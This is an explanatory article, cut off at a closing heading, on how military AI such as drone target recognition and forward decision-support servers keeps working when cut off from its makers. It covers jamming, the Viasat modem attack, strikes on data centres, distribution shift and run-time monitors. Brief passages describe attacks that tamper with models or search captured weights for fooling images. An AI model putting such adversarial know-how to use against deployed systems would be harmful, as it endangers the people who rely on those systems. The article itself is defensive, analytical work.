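# Military AI that must run without its developers or technicians: resilience and cybersecurity

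## Why a military AI system may be cut off from its makers

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, sort intelligence, plan operations and draft documents. The companies and laboratories that build these systems normally maintain them over the internet, but in military use this is often not possible. Jamming may cut a drone's connection, engineers may be unwilling to travel to a server in a cellar near the front, or a defence ministry may install the software on a secret network that the vendor is not allowed to access. The system then has to run as its makers left it, operated by people who did not build it and mostly cannot repair it, while an enemy tries to break it. The field of resilience deals with how much useful work a system still does after something has gone wrong, and cybersecurity deals with protecting it from people who want to disable, misuse or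 copy it.

### What a developer does for a working model

An AI system is built around a model, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "tank". Engineers train the model by running many examples through it, measuring how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time until errors are acceptably rare. Those numbers, called the model weights, hold most of what the developer paid for, and anyone with a file of the weights can copy the model and run it. Running a trained model on new inputs is called inference.

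Training a model takes huge datasets and a data centre, but running the trained model (inference) can take far less computing power. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that engineers can compress a small, specialised model to fit a processor such as Nvidia's Jetson, while general-purpose models on the scale of ChatGPT stay in the cloud, in large data centres that users reach over a network. An edge device is a computer at or near the point of use, such as on a drone or in a vehicle, that runs its model locally. Armies want edge devices mainly because they need no connection to produce an answer.

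Most deployed models are also frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed until someone installs a replacement. A frozen model does not learn from new cases, so if it mistakes a plywood decoy for a launcher on Monday, it will make the same mistake with the same picture on Friday. A civilian chatbot may be frozen too, but its developer can replace the weights more easily.

A civilian AI service has a staff that works on it every day. They use usage data to see which requests are growing and which ones the model handles badly, and they receive automatic fault reports after crashes. Engineers patch security holes in the surrounding software and retrain the model when its training data no longer match current conditions. A support desk helps users who cannot make sense of an output. If the model begins to do harm, the developer can go back to an earlier version or switch the service off for everybody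 at once. Users see little of this work, so it is easy to credit the model with reliability that comes in good part from its upkeep.

### A cut link, a missing technician, a closed network

Three circumstances take that upkeep away, and they need separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A military AI system may have no connection, or only a weak or intermittent one, to headquarters, the cloud or the developer. American military writing abbreviates these conditions as DDIL, which CSIS spells out as "disconnected, disrupted, intermittent, or limited". Working under them is called disconnected operation. The enemy may cut the link, or a unit may choose radio silence because radio emissions give away the position of a command post.

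Even when the link works well enough, there may be nobody on site with the skill to use remote help. Someone also has to be there to replace a failed disk or fix a machine that will not start, and sending technicians forward has become dangerous. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the London defence institute RUSI based on visits to Ukrainian units, describes Russian forces systematically locating and striking command posts, radars, electronic warfare positions and drone pilots. Defenders also attack the supply roads behind the fighting, often because troops are easier to hit while resupplying than while in contact with the enemy. Technicians would have to travel on those roads. If only a contractor's employees have the necessary skill, the army may have nobody of its own to send.

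The owner of a closed network deliberately cuts it off with an air gap, a physical separation from the internet and other outside networks that also shuts out the vendor's staff. The people who know the model best cannot see its logs, and any correction has to pass whatever inspection the owner requires. The owner accepts this because an attacker could also use a maintenance connection to get in. CSIS makes this point about power and water plants, where remote monitoring, vendor maintenance and cloud oversight have reduced the isolation of networks that were once local.

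How much these absences matter depends on the system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. They sort the systems by function, from decision support and weapon guidance to logistics and office work. Claims about reliability need the same caution, as three quite different systems show.

A target-recognition model on a strike drone is one example. Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock, which Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, describes in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot marks a target on the video feed, and the onboard software keeps following it for the last seconds of the flight if the signal is lost. Pilots often lose the signal just before impact, mostly because of Russian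 jamming, though a steep dive can also turn a satellite antenna away from the sky. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes a computing system that compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

Another is a decision-support server at a forward post. It gathers feeds from drones, radars and intercepted messages, marks what it classifies as enemy vehicles or positions, and may rank possible responses for a commander. Wood and colleagues cite Palantir's MetaConstellation as a large system of this kind, in which separate models analyse images and text and users can ask questions in plain language. A version for the front would run on a ruggedised computer in a bunker or vehicle, and the soldiers there would be its users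 rather than its engineers.

The last is a large language model on a classified cloud. A language model is trained on text and produces text, and vendors advertise such models to armed forces for briefings and draft reports. The model sits in a guarded data centre with good power and cooling, and cleared administrators keep the machines running, but the vendor doesn't have its usual access.

| System | Link cut | No technician present | Network closed to the vendor |
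|---|---|---|---|
| Target-recognition model on a drone | Expected on many flights, from seconds to the whole route | Always in flight; back at base it depends on the unit | Not necessarily: the maker may be able to work on it between flights |
| Decision-support server at a forward post | Frequent, and of unpredictable length | The normal condition | Likely if it handles classified data |
| Large language model on a classified cloud | Uncommon, but users lose everything if it happens | Administrators are present; experts on the model may not be | Permanent and intended |

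The forward server is in the hardest position of the three. A drone is out of reach for one flight, and a classified cloud has staff and spare machines. But all three absences can affect the forward server at once, and it still has to work the following week.

### How links fail in war

Jamming is the transmission of radio signals that drown out the ones a receiver needs. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the link between a drone and its pilot to a song, in which a jammer can play something louder, or something so similar that the listener can no longer follow the words. Depending on their programming, some drones then fly on, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. Engineers designed this fallback for accidental signal loss, but Secret's unit exploits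 it by switching the jammer on and off, so that the drone flies back and forth until it runs out of fuel.

How often links fail is harder to establish. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads the electronic warfare department of Ukraine's Ground Forces, says electronic warfare neutralises more than 50 per cent of Russian aerial targets, according to Censor.NET's report *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*. He is describing his own branch's success, so the number is best read as a claim. Figures that Ukraine's armed forces gave to RUSI are more credible because they go against Ukraine's own interest. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports these figures, which show that the share of GMLRS rockets hitting their targets fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023–2024, and often to about 8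 per cent in 2025. These rockets steer by satellite and inertial navigation. Jamming of satellite navigation and better Russian air defence both contributed significantly to the fall, and the figures do not separate their effects.

Some evidence suggests that control links can survive jamming. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, reports that interference with these links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, which use cheap commercial radios that hop between frequencies and get through gaps in the jamming. He found the video feed much more fragile, and a pilot who steers by video cannot see where the drone is going without it. The armies' own purchases also suggest that radio links are not dependable. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable behind them and have no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's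 National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

Someone other than the enemy can cut the link. On the night of 14 October 2026, terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian equipment began to lose their connection to Starshield, the military satellite service that the American company SpaceX runs alongside its commercial Starlink network. A defence ministry source in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026) said that SpaceX had set a speed limit of 160 km/h without warning, which disrupted interceptor drones, longer-range strike drones, reconnaissance and supply. Some units lost aircraft in flight, worth millions of dollars in total according to the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Starlink* (2026). Ukraine's ministry announced on 24 October that terminals again worked at more than 400 km/h, as The Indian Express reported in *How Starlink, Starshield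 pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Accounts of who ordered the limit conflict. Cybernews reported in *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026) that SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, said he had ordered it, while The Indian Express reported that he denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield.

The measured damage to air defence was modest. Cybernews reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 per cent to about 74 per cent during the restrictions. A change of three points over eleven days could be due to chance. The rate also leaves out missions that units cancelled, so it probably understates the damage.

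### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe within a few hours. The modems connected consumers to KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat. According to *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (Viasat, 2022), modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic shortly after 03:00 UTC, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. An intruder had meanwhile exploited a misconfigured VPN appliance, a gateway that gives remote users access to an internal network, and moved from there into the segment that technicians use to manage the service. The intruder then sent management commands, legitimate in form, to a large number of modems at once, overwriting key data in their memory. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems dropped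 off the network over about 45 minutes and did not attempt to reconnect. Most of the previously active modems in Ukraine went offline, and operators in Germany lost remote control of 5,800 wind turbines.

The military effect remains disputed. Viasat states that the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, cites a Ukrainian official who spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, and American officials who blamed the Russian military. Viasat's statement and the Ukrainian official's can both be true, because a public body that had bought the consumer service through a distributor would not have been among the users Viasat managed directly.

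For AI systems, how the attacker got in matters more than what was attacked. According to Viasat, the satellite and its supporting ground infrastructure were unharmed. The attacker disabled the modems through their management channel and needed no flaw in the modems' own software. An intruder can disable a whole fleet of devices through the same channel the maker uses to repair it. This is the practical case for closing a military network to its vendor, even if that makes upkeep harder.

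### Strikes on data centres

In early March 2026 Iran, under attack by the United States and Israel, struck back at Gulf states that host American bases. Drones directly hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and loss of power (Fortune, 2026) and warned of a long recovery (Bloomberg Government, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

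Cloud companies guard against the loss of a building by dividing each region into availability zones, physically separate sites that can stand in for one another. This works for fires and power cuts, which seldom strike two sites on the same day, but an enemy can attack two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the Iranian strikes in March knocked out two of AWS's three zones in the Emirates together. AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline. On 15 September AWS conceded that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had moved in time. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report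 in The Times of Israel, states that AWS had begun advising customers to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed, so they had about a month to act.

These were commercial sites, so the strikes are only indirect evidence of the risk to a classified cloud. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including some intelligence functions that use Anthropic's language model Claude, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that nobody outside knows whether the strikes affected any of it. Iran's Fars news agency claimed that the Bahrain site was a deliberate target because of its military role; AWS declined to comment. The strikes show that a large data centre is a fixed and visible target. Its cooling units stand in the open, and an attacker who destroys enough of them can take the building offline without touching the servers. A staff officer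 whose language model runs in such a building loses access to it when the building or the cables to it fail, whereas a drone with its model on board can keep using it.

### Why absence raises the security bar

A system that nobody can reach is harder to maintain and defend, and attacks on it are harder to notice. The staff of a civilian service can see when something odd happens to several customers, but an isolated crew has only its own machine to judge by. When the Starshield terminals failed in October 2026, one Ukrainian drone crew blamed the weather because the ordinary Starlink terminal still worked, a soldier told Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The crew understood what had happened only in the morning, when they found that the other Starshield terminals had stopped too. Tampering with a model can be harder to notice than a dead terminal. If an intruder alters a target-recognition model so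 that it overlooks one kind of vehicle, the result looks like the occasional error that every such model makes, and a crew with no outside comparison has little reason to suspect an attack.

Once someone finds a flaw, attackers can exploit it until a patch is delivered in person or over a connection. For a time, Secret's unit could send Russian drones a false command to reconnect to their operator. A drone that obeyed dropped its real controller, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. Such methods can stop working overnight, he told The Kyiv Independent, when Russian engineers change the programming or the hardware. If engineers could not get access to the drones, the same command would keep working against every aircraft of the type. Repairs can take weeks when a remote fix is not enough. After the KA-SAT attack, Viasat restored some modems remotely, but five weeks later it had also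 shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors, even though a factory reset could fully restore a damaged modem. Most of this work took place in countries at peace, where couriers were available and roads were open.

The enemy may also capture the device. Strike drones fly towards the enemy and some fail to explode, and a retreating unit may leave its server behind. In October 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency identified 37 foreign-made components in Kometa, a module that protects Russian drones against interference with satellite navigation. It has also documented a navigation system on a recent Geran-4 drone that finds its way by comparing the ground below with reference images stored on board. Such detailed findings suggest that analysts had the hardware or very good documents about it. An opponent who captures an AI system can try to copy its weights. He can also show the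 model one image after another until he finds some that fool it, and every other drone with the same frozen weights will then make the same mistake.

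## How an AI system becomes less reliable when nobody can correct it

A system can fail in the field even if no enemy attacks it. Conventional software, in which programmers write every rule by hand, sometimes fails because people use it in ways its makers did not expect. A machine-learning model can also fail because its weights stay the same while the things it has to recognise change. The first kind of failure is easier to follow, and the Patriot air defence system's failure in the 1991 Gulf War is a well-documented example.

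### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts the object's next position from its speed and the time of the last detection. The computer then marks out an area around that position, called the range gate, and processes only radar returns from inside it. If an object appears there, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the system cannot track the missile.

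The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds with a fractional part. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The errors that GAO published match a value for one tenth that stops after 23 binary places. On that basis the arithmetic is:

1. The stored value of one tenth is 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 = 0.09999990463, so the computer loses 0.00000009537 seconds with every tick.
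2. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times.
3. The computed time is then 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds behind.
4. A Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second covers 2,000 × 0.3433 = 687 metres in that time.

GAO's table also gives 0.3433 seconds and 687 metres, and step 4 uses the speed those figures imply. GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Both shifts are far larger than the system could tolerate. Patriot officials told GAO that the system stops tracking a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after about 20 hours, when the shift is 137 metres.

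The Patriot's designers expected it to move around Europe, work for a few hours at each site and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2. In that role the clock error would hardly have mattered. At Dhahran the battery stayed in one place and had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

The army had known of the problem for two weeks. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours. The Israelis had connected external data recorders to their Patriots, while American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared an unexpected shutdown. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody ran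 a battery that long. The error grows in proportion to time, so officials could have calculated from the Israeli figure that the shift would reach 50 per cent at about 20 hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime air and ground transport took time to arrange.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so the soldiers at Dhahran could have cleared the error if someone had told them to restart every few hours. GAO checked the army's explanation against the program's instructions, which makes the cause about as certain as findings of this kind can be. GAO did not establish that firing at the Scud would have destroyed it.

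### Fixed weights and changing conditions

The Patriot's error was in its code, and engineers could calculate it to a ten-thousandth of a second. A trained model can become unreliable without any such error. A frozen model makes more mistakes once its inputs no longer resemble its training examples.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) defines distribution shift as a difference between the distribution of the data a model receives after deployment and that of its training data. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct label. The training examples come from a probability distribution P(x, y), and a well-trained model has a low average error under P. Examples in the field come from a distribution Q(x, y). If Q differs from P, a low error under P does not guarantee a low error under Q.

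The joint distribution of images x and labels y has two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). P(x) describes how often each sort of image occurs, and P(y | x) describes which label is right for a given image. Snow changes P(x) because it makes tanks look different, though they should still be labelled as tanks. Researchers call this covariate shift. They call it semantic shift when the enemy fields a vehicle for which the model has no label. P(y | x) can also change by itself. If an army starts to carry rocket launchers in ordinary lorries, the images look the same as before, but "lorry" may no longer be the right label.

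*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that recognises targets in radar images, lists many changes the software must withstand, including new target types and imaging conditions, different sensors, changes in the target's orientation, and jamming. Grouping these changes by cause helps a unit at the front.

**New objects and camouflage.** Accounts from Ukraine disagree about how well current software handles concealment. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that it counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the front, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He gave no count of targets, but he has no commercial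 reason to understate what such systems can do. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris, though the cause cannot be determined from the footage.

**New sensors, weather and surroundings.** The American targeting platform Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Terrain also matters, because Maven's staff labelled huge numbers of images from operations in Africa and the Middle East, mostly of deserts and the vehicles common there. According to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to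 Answer*, repeating Maven's success elsewhere would take additional work even with the same models and sensors.

Unlike the weather, an enemy adapts to a model's weaknesses. Once he finds that netting over a gun barrel prevents detection, he will put netting on every gun, and an error that was rare in testing will become common. A model that nobody can retrain becomes less reliable with each new trick. The CSIS study of Ukraine concludes that target-recognition models therefore need continuous updates from the battlefield. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the AI models on board may need to change within days or hours.

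### Why a wrong answer can come with high confidence

Most image classifiers give a confidence figure with each label. Users tend to treat a high figure as a sign that the label is reliable, which the usual calculation does not justify. The network computes a raw score for every label it can assign. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives percentages that add up to 100.

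A model with only three labels, tank, lorry and launcher, cannot label a tractor "none of these". If the raw scores for the tractor are 6, 1 and 0, raising e to each score gives about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "tank" is 403.4 ÷ 407.1, or 99 per cent. This figure depends only on how far the score for "tank" exceeds the other two, and the calculation does not include how closely the picture resembles anything in the training data.

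A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. To test this, engineers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. If the model is overconfident, engineers can often correct it by dividing all its raw scores by a constant, which pulls the percentages closer together. But they need labelled examples to choose the constant, and one that suits the training conditions may be wrong for conditions at the front.

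An experimental US Air Force targeting program was overconfident when tested on unfamiliar data, Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One in 2021 (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). Developers had trained it on data from one sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson gave only rounded figures, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test illustrates overconfidence but does not measure it precisely.

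### Measured losses of accuracy

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) tested how well camera-based landmine detectors trained in one country work in another. Their dataset contains 33,771 images of harmless stand-ins for two small mines, the PFM-1 "Butterfly" and the PMA-2 "Starfish". They trained 35 detectors from nine families on images of grass and gravel in Italy, then tested each one on unseen Italian images and on images from the United States, where the vegetation, slope, camera angle and look of the mines differed.

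The main score, mAP@50, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many mines a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises. A detection counts if the predicted box and the true box share at least half of the area they jointly cover. Recall is the share of mines found, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. All 35 detectors scored lower on the American images, though by very different amounts. Five of them show the range, with each pair of figures running from Italy to the United States:

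| Detector | mAP@50 | Recall | Precision | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 → 0.470 | 84.7% → 39.7% | 91.8% → 45.9% | 401 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 → 0.799 | 80.5% → 67.5% | 93.2% → 88.3% | 22 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 → 0.746 | 78.5% → 57.5% | 90.1% → 85.9% | 52 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 → 0.449 | 76.4% → 36.1% | 91.1% → 97.8% | 109 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 → 0.187 | 70.2% → 18.4% | 92.8% → 54.0% | 110 |

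YOLOv12-Small had the best score in Italy, but it missed about 60 of every 100 mines in the United States, compared with 15 in Italy. An army that chose its detector by the Italian test would therefore have picked one whose score fell by almost half in the United States. RF-DETR-Large's performance dropped least, but it has about 15 times as many weights as YOLOv12-Small and ran at a small fraction of its speed on the same data-centre processor, which is a serious drawback on a drone.

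D-FINE-XLarge's failures would be the hardest to notice in use. In the United States, nearly all its alarms were correct, a higher share than in Italy, but it found only a little over a third of the mines. Soldiers who checked its alarms would find a mine almost every time and could easily conclude that it was working well.

The study also shows how easily a labelling error can distort the measured effect of a shift. In the original version of the dataset, the codes for the two mines were swapped in the American labels. Five YOLOv8 detectors trained on the original labels scored an average of 10.1 per cent on the American images. When the researchers corrected only the codes and rescored the same predictions, the average rose to 35.0 per cent. The remaining drop is real, but it comes from one pair of countries and surrogate mines in plain view, and several conditions changed at once, so an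 army cannot use it to work out how much of the loss a new camera angle alone would cause.

Losses were smaller in an easier task, labelling whole aerial scenes. Almansour and Tonguz trained classifiers on one public image collection and tested them on another with matching labels. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a fairly small network, fell from 98.21 to 84.37 per cent, so it made almost nine times as many errors. Larger networks lost less. The problem remains in newer detectors that find objects from a written description instead of a fixed list of labels. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found that they can appear effective on clean aerial images but fail on crowded satellite scenes with objects of many sizes.

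Armies often have few pictures of enemy equipment and fill the gap with artificial ones, so the training images differ from real ones before the system leaves the laboratory. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) at US Navy and Air Force laboratories trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Classifiers with no special preparation identified only 11 to 26 per cent of real radar images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. After the team added heavy random noise to the training images, accuracy rose to between 73 and 92 per cent. They chose the amount of noise by its results on those same real images, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

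### How a device can detect unfamiliar inputs

All these experiments needed the correct labels, which a crew in the field does not have. A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the system while it runs and can trigger a fallback mode. Without the labels, it has to rely on indirect signs of error. Most monitors estimate how unusual an input is.

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the AI system's confidence is low. In Almansour and Tonguz's test on a graphics processor, it took about a quarter of a millisecond per image but separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes poorly. When a familiar and an unfamiliar image were picked at random, the unfamiliar one had the lower confidence about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With the threshold set to classify 95 per cent of one group correctly, the monitor misclassified 83 per cent of the other. A crew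 would face either constant false alarms or a monitor that missed most unfamiliar scenes. Confidence is even less useful for catching missed objects because, as *TRIM* (2026) notes, a detector that overlooks an object may produce no candidate detection, and therefore no confidence figure to check.

Monitoring works better when it compares a batch of images instead of single ones. The monitor collects a window of recent inputs and tests statistically whether they could have come from the same distribution as a stored reference set. Almansour and Tonguz tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 images and found that detection generally improved with size, though the Cramér–von Mises test caught the shift in most windows of only 16. Their detection rate covers only shifted windows, so it does not measure how often the test would raise a false alarm on familiar images. A window also takes time to fill.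 A forward server that receives images all day can wait for 64 of them, but a strike drone that loses its link seconds before impact may have no time to act on the result.

**Distance from the training data.** A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers in its last hidden layer, just before it chooses a label. Images that the network treats as similar have similar lists, so an image whose list is far from all the training examples is probably unfamiliar. Rainey and colleagues used a method called deep k-nearest neighbours, which works as follows:

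1. Before deployment, run a set of n reference images through the network, record the list of numbers for each (256 numbers in their network) and scale every list to length one.
2. For each reference image, calculate the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the set.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, α. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one at position n × (1 − α) as the threshold. With 10,000 images and α = 1 per cent, that is the 9,900th.
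4. In the field, run each new image through the network, scale its list in the same way and calculate the distance to its k-th nearest reference image.
5. Raise an alarm if that distance exceeds the threshold.

The method needs no labels in the field and no expert to operate it. Ten thousand lists of 256 numbers take up about 10 megabytes at four bytes per number, which is little even for a drone. With k = 1 and α = 1 per cent, the team tested it on four copies of their radar classifier:

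| Images | Share that raised an alarm | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | High |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | High |
| Real radar, similar angle to training | 16–32% | Lower than on simulated images |
| Real radar, much steeper angle | 82–96% | Lower |
| Photographs of small objects, and random noise | 100% | Not applicable |

On familiar images, the false alarm rate was close to the chosen 1 per cent. The method missed between 4 and 18 per cent of images taken from the steeper angle, although this test set had only 114 images. On live video at 30 images per second, even a false alarm rate of 1.5 per cent would produce 27 alarms a minute with nothing unusual in view, so a practical monitor would have to wait for several alarms close together before responding.

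The second row is more troubling because the monitor flagged about half or more of the simulated images without noise, even though the classifier handled them well. Among the images from the steeper angle, the copy with the most alarms was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity cannot be used as a measure of poor performance. An alarm means that the model is outside the conditions its makers tested, but its answer may still be right. The monitor can also fail to flag a wrong answer. If launchers start to travel in ordinary lorries, the classifier may miss them, and the monitor will raise no alarm because the images are familiar.

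A device can run several separately trained models on the same image and raise an alarm when their answers differ. A less demanding version runs one network several times with random parts of it switched off. Lekhak and colleagues report that their earlier work used this technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, to flag unreliable classifications of ordnance, but only with simulated images. Every additional run uses computing time and battery power. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is correct if all the models learned from the same pictures, because they may have learned the same mistakes. All 35 landmine detectors had trained on the same Italian images, and all did worse in the United States.

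**Checks against physics or a second sensor.** Some detections are physically impossible, however high the model's confidence score. If a box is 40 pixels wide, the target is 1,000 metres away and the camera's focal length is equivalent to 2,000 pixels, the object is 40 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 20 metres across, which is too big for a tank. A vehicle cannot jump 300 metres between two video frames, and one that disappears in open ground for a single frame is probably still there. *TRIM* compares successive scans from a laser scanner, whereas earlier monitors judged each scan separately.

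A second sensor can help when it measures something different from the first. A thermal camera may pick out a warm engine under a net that hides the vehicle from an ordinary camera. Lekhak and colleagues cite a comparison in which ordinary cameras found the most objects lying on the surface, while magnetic and ground-penetrating methods were better suited to metallic or buried ones. Two sensors can therefore disagree when both are working properly, so the monitor's designer has to decide in advance which to trust for each type of target.

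Physical checks also depend on their inputs. The Patriot's range gate, for example, accepted an object as a Scud only if it appeared where a Scud should be. Because the system's clock was a third of a second behind, the gate excluded a real missile.

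## Designing a system to keep working without help

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the system can respond sensibly with no expert present, so designers have to decide in advance what the system will do when its communications link, hardware or model fails. They start by removing its dependence on anything outside it.

### Running the model on the device

The device needs its own maps, reference images and user accounts as well as the model's weights. If a forward server's login page checks passwords against a computer at headquarters, users may be unable to log in when the connection fails, even though the server holds a complete copy of its model. The simplest test is to unplug the network cable and run the system for as long as the mission will last.

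Memory is the first limit. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for most single processors. At half a byte per weight, it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one powerful workstation.

Power matters more for some devices than for others. A 100 watt-hour battery can run a 15-watt processor for a little under seven hours. That is ample for a drone that flies for twenty minutes and spends most of its energy on its motors, but far too little for a sensor that must watch a road for a week. The sensor's designer might leave the model switched off until a low-power motion detector wakes it. According to Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, limited computing power, memory and energy are also weaknesses in themselves, because they make a device easier to overload.

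### What compression costs in accuracy

The most common way to shrink a model is quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Engineers usually train models with 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so converting to 8 bits rounds each weight to the nearest of these. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, the values are 2 ÷ 255 ≈ 0.0078 apart, so any weight closer to zero than about 0.0039 becomes zero. The model shrinks to a quarter of its size and often runs faster.

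Two Google papers from 2018 used standard collections of everyday photographs to measure how much accuracy neural networks lose when their numbers are rounded. In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob and colleagues trained networks to tolerate the rounding. In *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, Krishnamoorthi tested both this method and rounding the weights after training.

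| Network and task | 32-bit | 8-bit | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelling images | 76.4% | 74.9% | Jacob and colleagues |
| ResNet-150, labelling images | 78.8% | 76.7% | Jacob and colleagues |
| MobileNet SSD, finding objects (score out of 100) | 22.1 | 21.7 | Jacob and colleagues |
| MobileNet, labelling images, one scale for each layer | 70.9% | 0.1% | Krishnamoorthi |
| MobileNet, labelling images, one scale for each channel | 70.9% | About 70% | Krishnamoorthi |

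Most of the losses are small, but MobileNet, a network designed for phones, became useless when Krishnamoorthi used one scale for each layer. Some channels in a MobileNet layer have much larger weights than others, so a scale wide enough for the largest weights rounds the small ones away. Giving each channel its own scale restored almost all the accuracy. An engineer who compresses a model for a drone therefore has to test the compressed version rather than rely on typical losses from the literature.

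Average accuracy can also hide which inputs a model gets wrong. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker and colleagues studied pruning, which removes the weights that contribute least. Heavily pruned networks had nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals but did disproportionately badly on unusual examples and on kinds of image that were rare in the training data. For a target-recognition model, the rare images might be of a new launcher or an ambulance. Testers need separate results for these, because a model could lose most of its ability to recognise ambulances with hardly any effect on its average accuracy.

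### Run-time assurance

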